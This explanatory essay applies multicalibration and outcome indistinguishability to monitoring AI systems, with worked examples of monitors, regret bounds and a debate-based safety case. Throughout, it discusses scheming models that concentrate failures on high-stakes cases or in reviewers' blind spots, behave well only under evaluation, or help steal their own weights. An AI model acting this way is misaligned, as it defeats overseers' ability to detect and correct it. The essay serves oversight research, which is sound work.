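# Multicalibration and subsequence guarantees against targeted failures in AI oversight

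## How can an AI system that is almost always right still fail where it matters most?

An AI system with an excellent average record can still fail on the few cases where failure does the most damage. Some AI safety researchers are therefore interested in guarantees that hold on subsets of cases as well as on average. One is multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match how often the predicted events happen, both over all cases and within each of many overlapping groups. Computer scientists devised it to make predictions about people as reliable for small subgroups as for the whole population. The theory of online learning, which studies learners that make decisions over many rounds, has similar guarantees that bound a learner's loss on selected rounds as well as over the whole sequence.

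An AI system's overseer is the people and trusted programs that check its actions. A failure is an action that is wrong by the overseer's standard, such as a false answer or code that leaks a password. The error rate, ε, is the fraction of all cases on which the system fails. A group is any set of cases that a rule picks out, such as "actions that change access rights". Groups may overlap, and the mass of a group is the fraction of all cases that fall in it. A high-stakes case is one in which a single failure can do unacceptable harm. Targeted failures occur on chosen cases, usually rare and high-stakes ones, while the error rate stays low.

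### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions in a company's computer systems and fails on 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Suppose also that 500 of the actions are high-stakes, such as changes to access rights or to the code that trains the next model. This group has a mass of 0.05%.

If the failures land at random, each high-stakes action has a 0.1% chance of failing, so the expected number of high-stakes failures is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The chance of at least one is about 39%, and the chance of five or more is below 1 in 5,000. If something instead chooses where the failures land, all 500 high-stakes actions can fail, with 500 failures left over for ordinary work. The average error rate would still be 0.1%, but the rate within the high-stakes group would be 100%.

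If a group makes up a fraction μ of cases, an average error rate of ε guarantees only that the group's own error rate is at most ε/μ. Here ε/μ = 0.001/0.0005 = 2, or 200%, so the system could fail on every case in the group. For the average alone to ensure that at most five of the 500 high-stakes cases fail, the error rate would have to be five in a million, 200 times lower than the one assumed. To rule out even one high-stakes failure this way, the system would have to make no errors in the whole million.

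Random spot checks do little to reveal whether failures are targeted. An overseer who inspects 1,000 random actions expects to find one failure either way. If failures are targeted, there is an even chance that this one is high-stakes, which should raise suspicion, but a single observation is weak evidence.

### What a calibrated monitor adds

An overseer seldom inspects every action, and so relies on a monitor that estimates the probability that each action is a failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists classifiers that output harm probabilities as one way to detect misuse of a model.

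The usual first requirement for such probabilities is calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates it with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Likewise, of the actions to which a calibrated monitor assigns a 2% probability of failure, 2% should fail. Let y be 1 if action x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the monitor's prediction. The monitor is perfectly calibrated if E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that it outputs, where E stands for the average.

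Calibration makes predictions usable for decisions. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 0.1 and getting soaked is a loss of 0.9, so a person who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. The same rule is the best one for someone who has only a calibrated forecast, even a crude one. An overseer can use the same reasoning to set a threshold for inspection.

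Calibration is a weak defence against targeted failures, however. As Gopalan and Hu point out, a predictor that always outputs the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In the worked example, a monitor that gives all 1,000,000 actions a 0.1% probability of failure passes the test, whether the failures fall at random or include all 500 high-stakes actions. A monitor that gives different actions different probabilities can also pass without identifying the high-stakes failures. It might assign 1% to a pool of 50,000 actions that includes the high-stakes ones. If those 500 all fail and the other 49,500 succeed, exactly 1% of the pool fails, so the prediction is calibrated even though the correct probability was 100% for the high-stakes actions and zero for the rest.

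This happens because calibration averages over everyone who receives the same number. Gopalan and Hu mention a disease-risk model that is calibrated for the general population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to change the overall figures much. They also note that two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, since each figure describes a different collection of days. Multicalibration reduces this problem by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection. It helps with the 500 actions only if some group in the collection closely matches them.

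### When the average is enough

In some settings, an overseer can reasonably care about the average and little else. In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This condition is stronger than it may sound, because it requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from human control.

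Under that condition, retraining on recent data handles changing circumstances. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until the overseer adds the new cases to the training data and the system adapts. Each bad decision in the meantime does little harm, so the total harm is small too. Nobody has to foresee the difficult cases.

Christiano's formal version uses four quantities:

- T is the total number of decisions.
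- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system, one that does what people intend, at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs, and so the most that any one decision can cost.
- k is the latency of retraining: data gathered up to step t can shape the decision at step t + k.

The low-stakes goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned system's, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of". The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The allowed shortfall grows with √T, so the shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows.

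The argument for the bound, with k = 1, starts from a run in which every decision is aligned and replaces the aligned decisions with the actual ones, one step at a time. At step t the replacement reduces U by U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y*[t] is the aligned output and y[t] the actual one. The total shortfall, which learning theorists call regret, is the sum of these T differences. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of examples, keeps this sum within the required bound if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is the lowest point) and the aligned model stays fixed. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Christiano concedes that a proof is out of reach for them, but argues informally that similar behaviour is likely if the aligned model is not much harder to find by training than an unaligned one. The argument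 also assumes an objective that measures U correctly, which no one has in practice.

In the worked example, with T = 1,000,000, k = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound allows a shortfall of 1,000ρ, enough for 1,000 decisions to each go as wrong as possible. This is negligible if ρ is the harm from a clumsy sentence, but if ρ is the harm from a stolen model or a sabotaged safety test, the bound is still true but useless. It limits only the sum of the T terms, not how the shortfall is distributed among them, so 500 chosen decisions can account for half of it. Retraining after the first failure may come too late.

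That is the high-stakes setting, and Christiano does not claim to solve it. He splits alignment roughly into "low stakes and handling catastrophes", and says researchers know how to define the first part but not quite how to formulate the second. He thinks low-stakes settings can still be harmful, because a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which humans understand. The distinction is still in use. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" as one of its three threat models.

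### How one safety case treats the errors that remain

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge or a model that imitates one. The agent then works in an offline datacentre, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre after each run.

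The argument has four steps. First, training reaches an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by playing differently. Second, at such an equilibrium the system errs on at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Third, continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher value ε. Fourth, an error rate of ε is too low for the system to cause an unacceptable outcome.

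Targeted failures threaten the last step. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about a system that schemes to produce harmful outputs precisely where human judgement cannot catch them, so that the remaining errors add up to a coordinated plan. Because they have no good way to tell where human judgement fails or what those errors would do, they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible consequence.

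In their notation this turns Christiano's bound into O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The first term is the loss from learning and adapting, as before. The second adds the full loss ρ for each of the ε′T errors that remain even when learning has gone as well as it can. With ε′ = 0.1% and k = 1, and again ignoring constants, both terms equal 1,000ρ at a million decisions. At a hundred million, the first is 10,000ρ and the second 100,000ρ. As the deployment gets longer, the loss per decision from learning shrinks, but the loss per decision from the remaining errors stays at ε′ρ.

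The argument works because the setting is restricted. Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could produce an unacceptable outcome, and argue that the agent cannot take that many in one run. If a run has 2,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the expected number of errors is two, well below Z if Z is 50. But this calculation assumes that the error rate holds within each run. Over 500 such runs, the same average could also come from one run with 1,000 errors and 499 with none. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep the rate steady, and on the resets to stop errors from accumulating across runs. They acknowledge that a system might interfere with the resets, or coordinate with its other copies without exchanging messages.

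In a high-stakes setting Z is 1, or close to it, and the last step fails by definition. The step before it also fails, because continued training corrects errors only after they have happened. UK AISI's research agenda (2025) describes the general problem. Learning theory can usually deliver a success rate of 1 − ε, but it treats the ε failures as random draws from the underlying data. The worst case for safety is an advanced model that can "strategically control the failures". UK AISI's *Learning Theory* has since put this to outside researchers as an open problem. Its research questions include whether it is possible to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases, and whether theory can link an adversary's influence to the severity of the resulting harm, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

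Buhl and colleagues also offer a reason for hope. They find it plausible that human error is "anticorrelated with the severity of error", meaning that people are best at catching the worst mistakes. If so, the 1,000 failures that survive in the worked example would be mostly trivial, and the 500 high-stakes actions would be among the safest. But they give no measurements to support this conjecture and say they are far from confident in it. It is also most believable when nothing is searching for the judges' blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the safety case's four authors, argues that training for human approval concentrates an AI's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

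### What concentrates the failures

Failures can concentrate in high-stakes cases without anyone intending it, simply because the inputs shift. Suppose an agent trained mostly on routine maintenance does badly in an unfamiliar outage because its training data contained few similar cases. If most of its high-stakes actions happen to occur during outages, its failures will fall there too. Shah and colleagues describe a similar category, mistakes, which arise mainly because the real world is complex. In their example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to reduce such risks drastically.

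An outside attacker chooses inputs deliberately, a case Shah and colleagues discuss under misuse. The error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor measure of this risk, because the attacker can search for one input that works and send it repeatedly. The attacker is limited by what they can see, which includes the system's replies but may not include the monitor's scores or the overseer's other checks.

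The third possibility is a model that chooses when to fail. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's call for research, describes systems that behave well in training and evaluation and do harm only under specific conditions, which may arise only after deployment. Such a model's failures can depend on anything it can compute about a case, including features the overseer has no rule for. Any guarantee that holds only over a limited collection of groups or tests may miss these failures, because they may fall on a set of cases that none of those groups or tests picks out.

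These sources can combine. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

### What can carry a guarantee

A guarantee against concentrated failures has to be a guarantee about something, and there are three candidates.

One option is a guarantee on the monitor's predictions. If the monitor's probabilities are right on the high-stakes group as well as overall, the overseer learns that the group is dangerous and can stop or inspect those actions. The failures do not become rarer until the overseer acts. The overseer builds and controls the monitor, so the guarantee need not depend on the good faith of the monitored system.

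An AI system may state how likely its answer is to be correct, or one AI may assign probabilities to another's claims, as in the form of debate that Buhl and colleagues consider. UK AISI's complexity agenda suggests asking such systems for outcome indistinguishability, which means that no test in a given class should be able to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the stated probabilities. Because the forecasts come from the system that the overseer is unsure about, the guarantee depends on a training process that rewards accurate forecasting.

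The last is the training of the AI's behaviour. Christiano's bound is a guarantee of this kind, because it limits how much worse the system's decisions are than an aligned system's. A stronger version would limit the loss on high-stakes rounds separately, not just the total loss. This comes closest to what an overseer wants because it concerns the harm itself. But the method learns from errors, so it needs some high-stakes failures, or convincing imitations of them, before it can prevent the rest.

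## What is multicalibration?

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 changes to a company's code and gives each a 1% probability of being bad. If 1,000 of them are bad, the monitor is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 2,000 of the changes alter access permissions, and 600 of those are bad. The true rate for access changes is then 30%. Of the other 98,000 changes, only 400 are bad, or about 0.4%. The monitor's estimates imply 20 bad access changes, which is 580 too few, and 980 bad changes elsewhere, which is 580 too many, so the errors cancel in the total.

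An overseer who inspects every change with an estimated risk of 10% or more would inspect nothing. Under multicalibration, if "changes to access permissions" is one of the chosen groups, the monitor can no longer assign a 1% risk to every change in that group.

### Origins in fairness research

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration with the example of a lender. Members of some community repay loans less often than average, so the lender gives all of them the same low probability of repayment. If that probability matches the community's true average, it is calibrated for the community, but the members who would repay are still denied loans. Checking calibration for a few large groups, such as races or sexes, does not reveal the problem, because the people harmed are a subgroup that nobody has named.

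Kearns, Neel and colleagues independently studied a related problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). In their example, a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It looks fair on each attribute alone but rejects every black woman. Kearns and colleagues compared acceptance rates and false positive rates, whereas multicalibration compares predicted probabilities with outcomes. They also formally defined an auditor as a procedure that examines a sample of a classifier's decisions and either passes the classifier or returns a group that it treats unfairly.

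Both papers address the risk that errors concentrate on a few people while the overall figures look good. This can happen by accident, as in the Gender Shades study of three commercial face recognition systems, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) cite in *Multiaccuracy*. All three systems were roughly 90% accurate at detecting gender on a popular benchmark, but accuracy differed by as much as 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. It can also be deliberate. Kim and colleagues' method makes no assumption about how the classifier was produced, so an adversary may have chosen it to err on one group while appearing accurate and fair overall. That is close to a targeted failure, except that the untrustworthy system is the predictor itself.

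### The definitions

As before, y is 1 if case x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the monitor's prediction. The test class C is a collection of groups, and the tolerance α is the largest deviation allowed. The mass of a group S is μ(S), and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is about right on every group. Formally, for every S in C:

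|E[ 1[x in S] · (p(x) − y) ]| ≤ α

The left side equals μ(S) times the gap between the average prediction and the average outcome in S. For access changes, this is 0.02 × |0.01 − 0.30| = 0.0058.

A predictor is multicalibrated if, in addition, its predictions are about right at each level within every group. For every S in C:

Σ_v |E[ 1[x in S] · 1[p(x) = v] · (v − y) ]| ≤ α

The sum has one term for each value v that the predictor outputs. Each term covers one cell, which is the set of cases in S that receive prediction v. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses this form. If the only group in C is the set of all cases, the condition is ordinary calibration.

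Multiaccuracy is weaker because errors at different prediction levels can cancel. Suppose the monitor gives 60% to a random half of the access changes and 0% to the other half. The average prediction is 30%, which is correct, so the monitor is multiaccurate on this group. But each half contains about 300 bad changes, and the overseer would let through all the bad changes marked 0%. The monitor is not multicalibrated, because 30% of the access changes it marks 0% are bad.

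Summing the error over levels prevents a monitor from evading the limit by splitting its error across many small cells. Some definitions instead limit the error in each cell separately. A monitor could then replace its single estimate of 1% with 100 slightly different values close to 1%, each given to 20 access changes. Each cell would have a mass of 0.0002 and an error of about 0.0002 × 0.29 = 0.000058, which might pass a limit on single cells, but the total for the group would still be 0.0058. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe this trick as an attack on approximate calibration. Rounding all predictions to a fixed grid also prevents it.

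### Weighted and conditional forms

Both formulas above weight each error by the mass of the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues originally used a conditional form, which measures the error within the group and ignores how large the group is:

- **Multiaccuracy, conditional form:** |E[p(x) − y | x in S]| ≤ α for every S in C.
- **Multicalibration, conditional form:** for every S in C, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group, |v − E[y | x in S, p(x) = v]| ≤ α at every remaining level v.

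The theorems assume that every group has a mass of at least γ. The definition exempts a fraction α of each group because some levels may contain too few cases to check.

Whether a monitor passes can depend on which form is used. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, the monitor that gives every change 1% satisfies the weighted form on access changes, where its weighted error is 0.0058, but fails the conditional form, because its error within the group is 0.29. A weighted tolerance of α allows an average error within a group S of up to α/μ(S). To limit that error to one percentage point for a group with a mass of 2%, α would have to be 0.0002.

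Researchers accept the weaker guarantee because small groups supply little data. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) gives this reason for letting the guarantee weaken as a group becomes rarer. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023), by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, notes that the conditional form is not achievable in general, so it assumes the learner can sample from each group directly. For an overseer, that would mean deliberately collecting and labelling access changes, however rare they are.

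Roth's draft textbook *Uncertain* uses a form between the two. It requires the average squared calibration error within a group S to be at most α/μ(S). As the group shrinks, the typical error is therefore allowed to grow in proportion to 1/√μ(S), the same rate as sampling noise. Halving a group's mass raises the permitted error by about 40%, whereas the weighted form would double it.

The forms can be converted into each other if no group is too small. Suppose every group has mass at least γ and the predictor satisfies weighted multicalibration with tolerance α²γ. Then the average error across levels within any group is at most α²γ/γ = α². The levels where the error exceeds α therefore hold at most a fraction α of the group, which is the fraction that the conditional form sets aside. For an error of one percentage point (α = 0.01) and a minimum mass of 2%, this conversion needs a weighted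 tolerance of two in a million. Neither form gives very rare groups much protection.

### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to build a multicalibrated predictor by repairing one cell at a time:

1. Start with any predictor. Theirs gives every case a probability of 1/2, but an existing monitor will do.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, usually about as wide as α, and treat all predictions in an interval as one level.
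3. Have an auditor search for a group S in C and a level v where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than α. The auditor skips any cell that contains less than a fraction αλ of its group.
4. Add the difference to every prediction in that cell, capping the results at 0 and 1.
5. Search again with the new predictions. When the auditor finds no more violations, replace each prediction with the average prediction in its interval.

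The skipped cells do not break the guarantee. There are at most 1/λ levels, and each skipped cell holds less than a fraction αλ of its group, so a group's skipped cells together hold less than a fraction α of it. The conditional form sets aside this same fraction.

In the code-change example, let C contain two groups, all changes and access changes, and let α be half a percentage point. Every change starts with a prediction of 1%. The group of all changes passes because 1% of them are bad. But the auditor finds that 30% of the 2,000 access changes are bad, so the algorithm adds 29 percentage points to their predictions, raising each to 30%.

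This correction creates a new violation. The 1% level now contains only the other 98,000 changes, of which about 0.41% are bad. For the group of all changes, the 1% prediction is therefore too high by 0.59 percentage points, slightly more than the tolerance. A second correction lowers these predictions to 0.41%, and the auditor finds no more violations. The overseer with a 10% threshold would now inspect the 2,000 access changes and find 600 of the 1,000 bad changes.

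The example assumes that the true rates are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from labelled cases. Each correction changes the cells, and so changes which estimates the auditor checks next. Making many such checks against the same sample can lead the algorithm to fit chance patterns in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore have the algorithm submit its current estimate for a cell. The reply confirms the estimate if it is close enough and gives a new value otherwise. They add noise to the replies with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single data point can influence the result.

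### Why the search ends

One correction can undo part of another, but the process always stops. Each correction lowers the squared error, E[(p(x) − y)²], by at least a fixed amount, and the squared error cannot fall below zero.

Take a cell A with mass m, and let Δ be the average outcome in A minus the average prediction there. The correction adds Δ to every prediction in A and changes nothing else. The squared error therefore falls by

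m · E[ (p(x) − y)² − (p(x) + Δ − y)² | x in A ]

= m · ( 2Δ · E[y − p(x) | x in A] − Δ² )

= m · ( 2Δ² − Δ² ) = mΔ²

The last line uses the definition Δ = E[y − p(x) | x in A]. Capping predictions at 0 and 1 cannot increase the error, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

The algorithm makes a correction only when |Δ| is greater than α. The cell contains at least a fraction αλ of its group, and the group has mass at least γ, so m is at least αλγ. Each correction therefore lowers the squared error by more than α² × αλγ = α³λγ. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot go below 0, so the algorithm makes fewer than 1/(α³λγ) corrections. If λ = α, this bound is 1/(α⁴γ). The final averaging step moves each prediction by at most λ, so the finished predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance α + λ.

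The argument also holds when the algorithm's estimate of Δ is imperfect. If the estimate is off by η, the squared error falls by m(Δ² − η²), which is positive as long as η is smaller than the gap Δ. If η is half of Δ, the reduction is three quarters of what an exact estimate would give.

In the example, the squared error starts at 0.0099. The first correction lowers it by 0.02 × 0.29² ≈ 0.0017, or about 17%, and the second lowers it by only 0.00003. With α = λ = 0.005 and γ = 0.02, the proof's upper bound from that starting error is nearly 800 million corrections, but the example needed only two. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that every correction repairs the smallest cell and the smallest gap that count as a violation.

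The same proof covers multiaccuracy, with whole groups in place of cells. Each correction then lowers the squared error by more than α²γ, so there are fewer than 1/(α²γ) corrections. Roth points out that their order does not matter, because each one adds a constant to a whole group whatever the current predictions are. If we ignore the caps, a single least-squares fit can therefore find all the shifts together. This does not work for multicalibration, because each cell depends on the predictions that earlier corrections produced.

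Multicalibration therefore does not require sacrificing accuracy. Each correction to an existing monitor makes its predictions more accurate on average, apart from small losses due to rounding. Some other fairness conditions lack this property. Requiring equal false positive rates across groups, for example, can conflict with accuracy when the groups really differ.

### Overlapping groups

A single code change might belong to three groups because it alters access permissions, comes from a newly deployed agent and touches the payment system. A correction for one of these groups also changes the averages of the other two. The proof that the algorithm stops still holds when groups overlap in this way. The algorithm also can't return to an earlier set of predictions, because each correction lowers the squared error.

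The requirements of different groups cannot contradict each other, because a predictor that gave every case its true probability of failure would satisfy all of them. The algorithm moves towards that predictor and stops when it finds no remaining error in any group in C.

The correction algorithm only ever estimates the average for one group at one level, so it doesn't need enough data to measure every combination of groups. A more obvious method, measuring the failure rate for each exact combination, works well with a handful of groups. But 30 overlapping groups can form 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion, and there are only 100,000 code changes to divide among them.

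Groups can also contain other groups, and the benefit of multicalibration often comes from these nested groups. Suppose the 600 bad changes among the 2,000 access changes are exactly those that grant rights to an outside account. A monitor that gives all 2,000 a 30% risk is calibrated on the access group, but it does not separate the bad changes from the harmless ones. If C also contains "grants rights to an outside account", exact multicalibration requires the monitor to give those 600 changes 100% and the other 1,400 access changes 0%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar example to argue for including subgroups of the groups that people already know to protect.

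### Groups that nobody has listed

The overseer can specify a kind of rule instead of thinking of each dangerous group in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues represent each group by a circuit, a small program that reads the features of a case and outputs 1 if the case belongs to the group. C might be every group that a short decision tree can pick out, or every group defined by a combination of four features. If each code change has 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million ways to choose four of them and specify whether each is present. One of these groups is changes to access permissions made at night by a new agent without a linked ticket, and C includes it even if nobody has written it down.

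The auditor can be an ordinary learning algorithm that tries to predict the monitor's errors, p(x) − y, from the features of each case, so it does not have to check the groups one by one. Any pattern it finds in the errors shows where to make a correction. Kim and colleagues used ridge regression and decision trees as auditors. The function that the auditor returns does not have to be a group in C. As long as it correlates with the errors, adjusting the monitor's predictions by a small multiple of it lowers the squared error, and a version of the stopping proof still applies. For some classes, though, the auditor's search is computationally hard in the worst case.

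The finished predictor also stays fairly simple. It consists of the starting predictor followed by a chain of corrections, each of which checks whether a case is in a certain group and at a certain level. If circuits of size s can compute the groups, and the tolerance and minimum mass are fixed, the predictor's size is proportional to s and does not depend on how many groups C contains.

Demanding calibration on every possible set of cases would be a mistake, because some set always contains exactly the failures that the monitor underrated. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it happened to misclassify. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who finds, after the outcomes are known, a set of people who did better than predicted. The learner may have been lazy and overlooked these people's potential, or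 they may simply have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore hold the learner responsible only for sets that an efficient rule could have identified from the data available beforehand.

This is why the groups must be computable within C. A rule such as "turned out to be bad" can't define a group, because the monitor has to make its prediction before anyone knows the outcome. The rule must also be simple enough to belong to C. Suppose outside accounts can be recognised only by following a long chain of references through the company's systems, but C contains only combinations of four surface features. The 600 bad changes may then not form a group in C, so a monitor that gives every access change a 30% risk could be multicalibrated over C even though a more capable observer could identify exactly which changes are bad.

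## What is outcome indistinguishability?

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for predicted probabilities. A predictor meets it if no test in a chosen class can distinguish actual outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the predictions. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, in response to an old question about what a probability means for an event that happens only once.

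A particular code change happens once, and it is either bad or not. If a monitor gives it a 30% risk, nobody can check that estimate by repeating the change a hundred times. If the monitor used only a few features, the overseer could group similar changes and count how many were bad. But with hundreds of features, there may never be two identical changes. Dwork and colleagues therefore use the predictions as probabilities to generate simulated outcomes, and ask whether those outcomes look like the real ones.

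Suppose half of all cases are certain to fail and the other half are certain to succeed, but no efficient procedure can guess which is which better than chance. An observer with limited computing power could not tell the real outcomes from coin flips, and could do no better than predict 1/2 for every case.

The idea comes from cryptography, where a pseudorandom number generator, a simple deterministic process, is good if no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness. Outcome indistinguishability instead uses a simple random model to imitate a world that may be complicated and deterministic.

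### The definition

As before, y is the outcome of case x and p(x) is the monitor's prediction. Let ỹ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. A test A is a program that takes a case and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. The monitor is outcome indistinguishable over the test class C, with tolerance δ, if for every test A in C:

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ δ

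The cases in real and simulated records come from the same distribution, and only the outcomes differ. The monitor passes a test if the test returns 1 equally often on both kinds of record. A result of 1 on a single record does not mean that the monitor has passed.

In the earlier example, one monitor assigned a 30% risk to each of the 2,000 access changes among 100,000 changes, although the 600 bad ones were exactly those that granted rights to an outside account. A test that returns 1 for every bad access change does so on about 0.6% of the records, whether the outcomes are real or simulated. A test that returns 1 only for bad access changes that grant rights to an outside account does so on 600 of the real records but only about 180 (30% of 600) of the simulated ones, a difference of 420 in 100,000, or 0.0042.

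As with multicalibration, the monitor can still pass if no test in C can recognise outside accounts. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not require predictions to be close to the true probabilities, so it is possible to learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can expose. If the overseer later obtains a feature that reveals outside accounts, the monitor may start to fail the tests, and the overseer can resume corrections from the monitor's current predictions.

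They also considered a stricter standard, in which tests could not tell the predictions themselves from the true probabilities. Nobody observes the true probabilities, and the standard turned out to be too strict. When outcomes are nearly deterministic, a single simple test is enough to force the predictions close to the truth, and getting that close is often infeasible.

### Four levels of access

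A test's power depends on what it is allowed to learn about the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which kind it has.

- With no access, the board has only the files and the outcomes.
- With sample access, it also has the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
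- With oracle access, it can also run the program on any other patient, for example to compare similar people.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

A board can always ignore extra information, so each step down the list makes the standard at least as demanding.

Oracle access is more powerful than sample access only when the board can choose its queries after seeing a case. Suppose the board must make all its queries beforehand and can keep only a fixed amount of notes. Dwork and colleagues show that sample access then works just as well, provided that the class has a version of each test for every possible set of notes. For an overseer, querying the monitor about variations on a suspicious action is therefore more useful than a round of trial queries before deployment.

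All these tests examine one record at a time, but an overseer might look at a whole log, where small differences can add up. For tests with oracle access, Dwork and colleagues prove that if no test of a given size has a gap above δ/m on one record, then no test of that size has a gap above δ on m independent records. A tolerance of 0.0001 on single records therefore allows a gap of up to 0.1 on a log of 1,000 independent records.

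### Why the first two levels match multiaccuracy and multicalibration

For a group S, let the test A_S return 1 when a case is in S and its outcome is a failure. The probability of a 1 is E[1[x in S] · y] on real outcomes and E[1[x in S] · p(x)] on simulated ones. The gap is

|E[1[x in S] · (p(x) − y)]|

which is the quantity that the weighted form of multiaccuracy limits. If C contains A_S for every group, no-access indistinguishability with tolerance δ therefore gives multiaccuracy with tolerance δ. For the monitor that gave every code change a 1% risk, the test for access changes returns 1 on 0.6% of real records and 0.02% of simulated ones. The gap of 0.0058 is the same error as before. To get the conditional form with tolerance α, the overseer needs δ = αγ, where γ is the mass of the smallest group.

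The converse also holds. Any deterministic test without access to the predictions is determined by two groups of cases: those where it returns 1 if the outcome is a failure, and those where it returns 1 if the outcome is a success. If the average prediction is within δ/2 of the average outcome in both groups, the test's gap is at most δ.

With sample access, tests can also check calibration. The earlier monitor that gave 60% to a random half of the access changes and 0% to the rest had the right average, so A_S doesn't detect a problem. But a test that also receives the prediction can return 1 for "a bad access change with a prediction of 0%". About 300 of the 100,000 real records fit that description, and none of the simulated ones do. Each test of this kind checks one of the cells that multicalibration checks.

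If the monitor uses m prediction levels, Dwork and colleagues need indistinguishability with tolerance α²γ/m to guarantee conditional multicalibration with tolerance α. For an error of one percentage point (α = 0.01), a smallest group of 2% (γ = 0.02) and 100 levels, the required tolerance is two in a hundred million. The reverse conversion has a much looser requirement, since multicalibration with tolerance δ/4 over the corresponding groups gives sample-access indistinguishability with tolerance δ. In both directions, the groups are about as hard to compute as the tests.

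### What the stronger levels cost

Dwork and colleagues give one algorithm for all four levels. It generalises the correction algorithm for multicalibration, but searches for a test A whose gap is larger than δ instead of a cell with the wrong average. It then adds (Δ/2) · (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) to each prediction, where Δ is the signed gap (real minus simulated), and again caps the results at 0 and 1.

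The term A(x, 1) − A(x, 0) is zero wherever the test's result does not depend on the outcome, so the update leaves the predictions there unchanged. Elsewhere it moves predictions in the direction that reduces the gap. Each update reduces the average squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 3δ²/4, so the number of updates is at most a constant times 1/δ².

The size of the finished predictor depends on the level of access. With no access or sample access, each update adds little more than two copies of a test, so if the tests have size s, the predictor has size at most about s/δ². With oracle access, a test may query the predictor up to q times. Each new predictor must then include a copy of the old one for every query, so its size multiplies at each update and the bound becomes s · q^O(1/δ²). If δ = 0.1 and each test makes ten queries, then ignoring constants, the first bound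 is 100 times the size of a test and the second is 10¹⁰⁰ times. With code access, the exponent can grow exponentially in 1/δ². None of these bounds depends on how complicated the real process is.

If counting cliques is as hard as is commonly assumed, no algorithm can remove this growth entirely. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. As far as anyone knows, counting cliques of size k in a network of n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues construct an artificial world where the cases are networks and the outcomes are yes-or-no facts derived from clique counts. The cases fall into blocks, with larger cliques in each successive block.

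A test can check the outcomes in one block without doing the hard count. The number of cliques of size k that contain a given point equals the number of cliques of size k − 1 among its neighbours. The test can therefore query the predictor about the smaller count for every point, add up the answers and divide by k. If the predictor is right on most cases in one block, the test can use those answers to check the next block, and so on up to the hardest. A predictor that passes every test must therefore solve the hardest problem on most inputs, even though each test runs in about n³ steps however large the cliques are. With k blocks, a tolerance of 1/(100k) is enough for this result.

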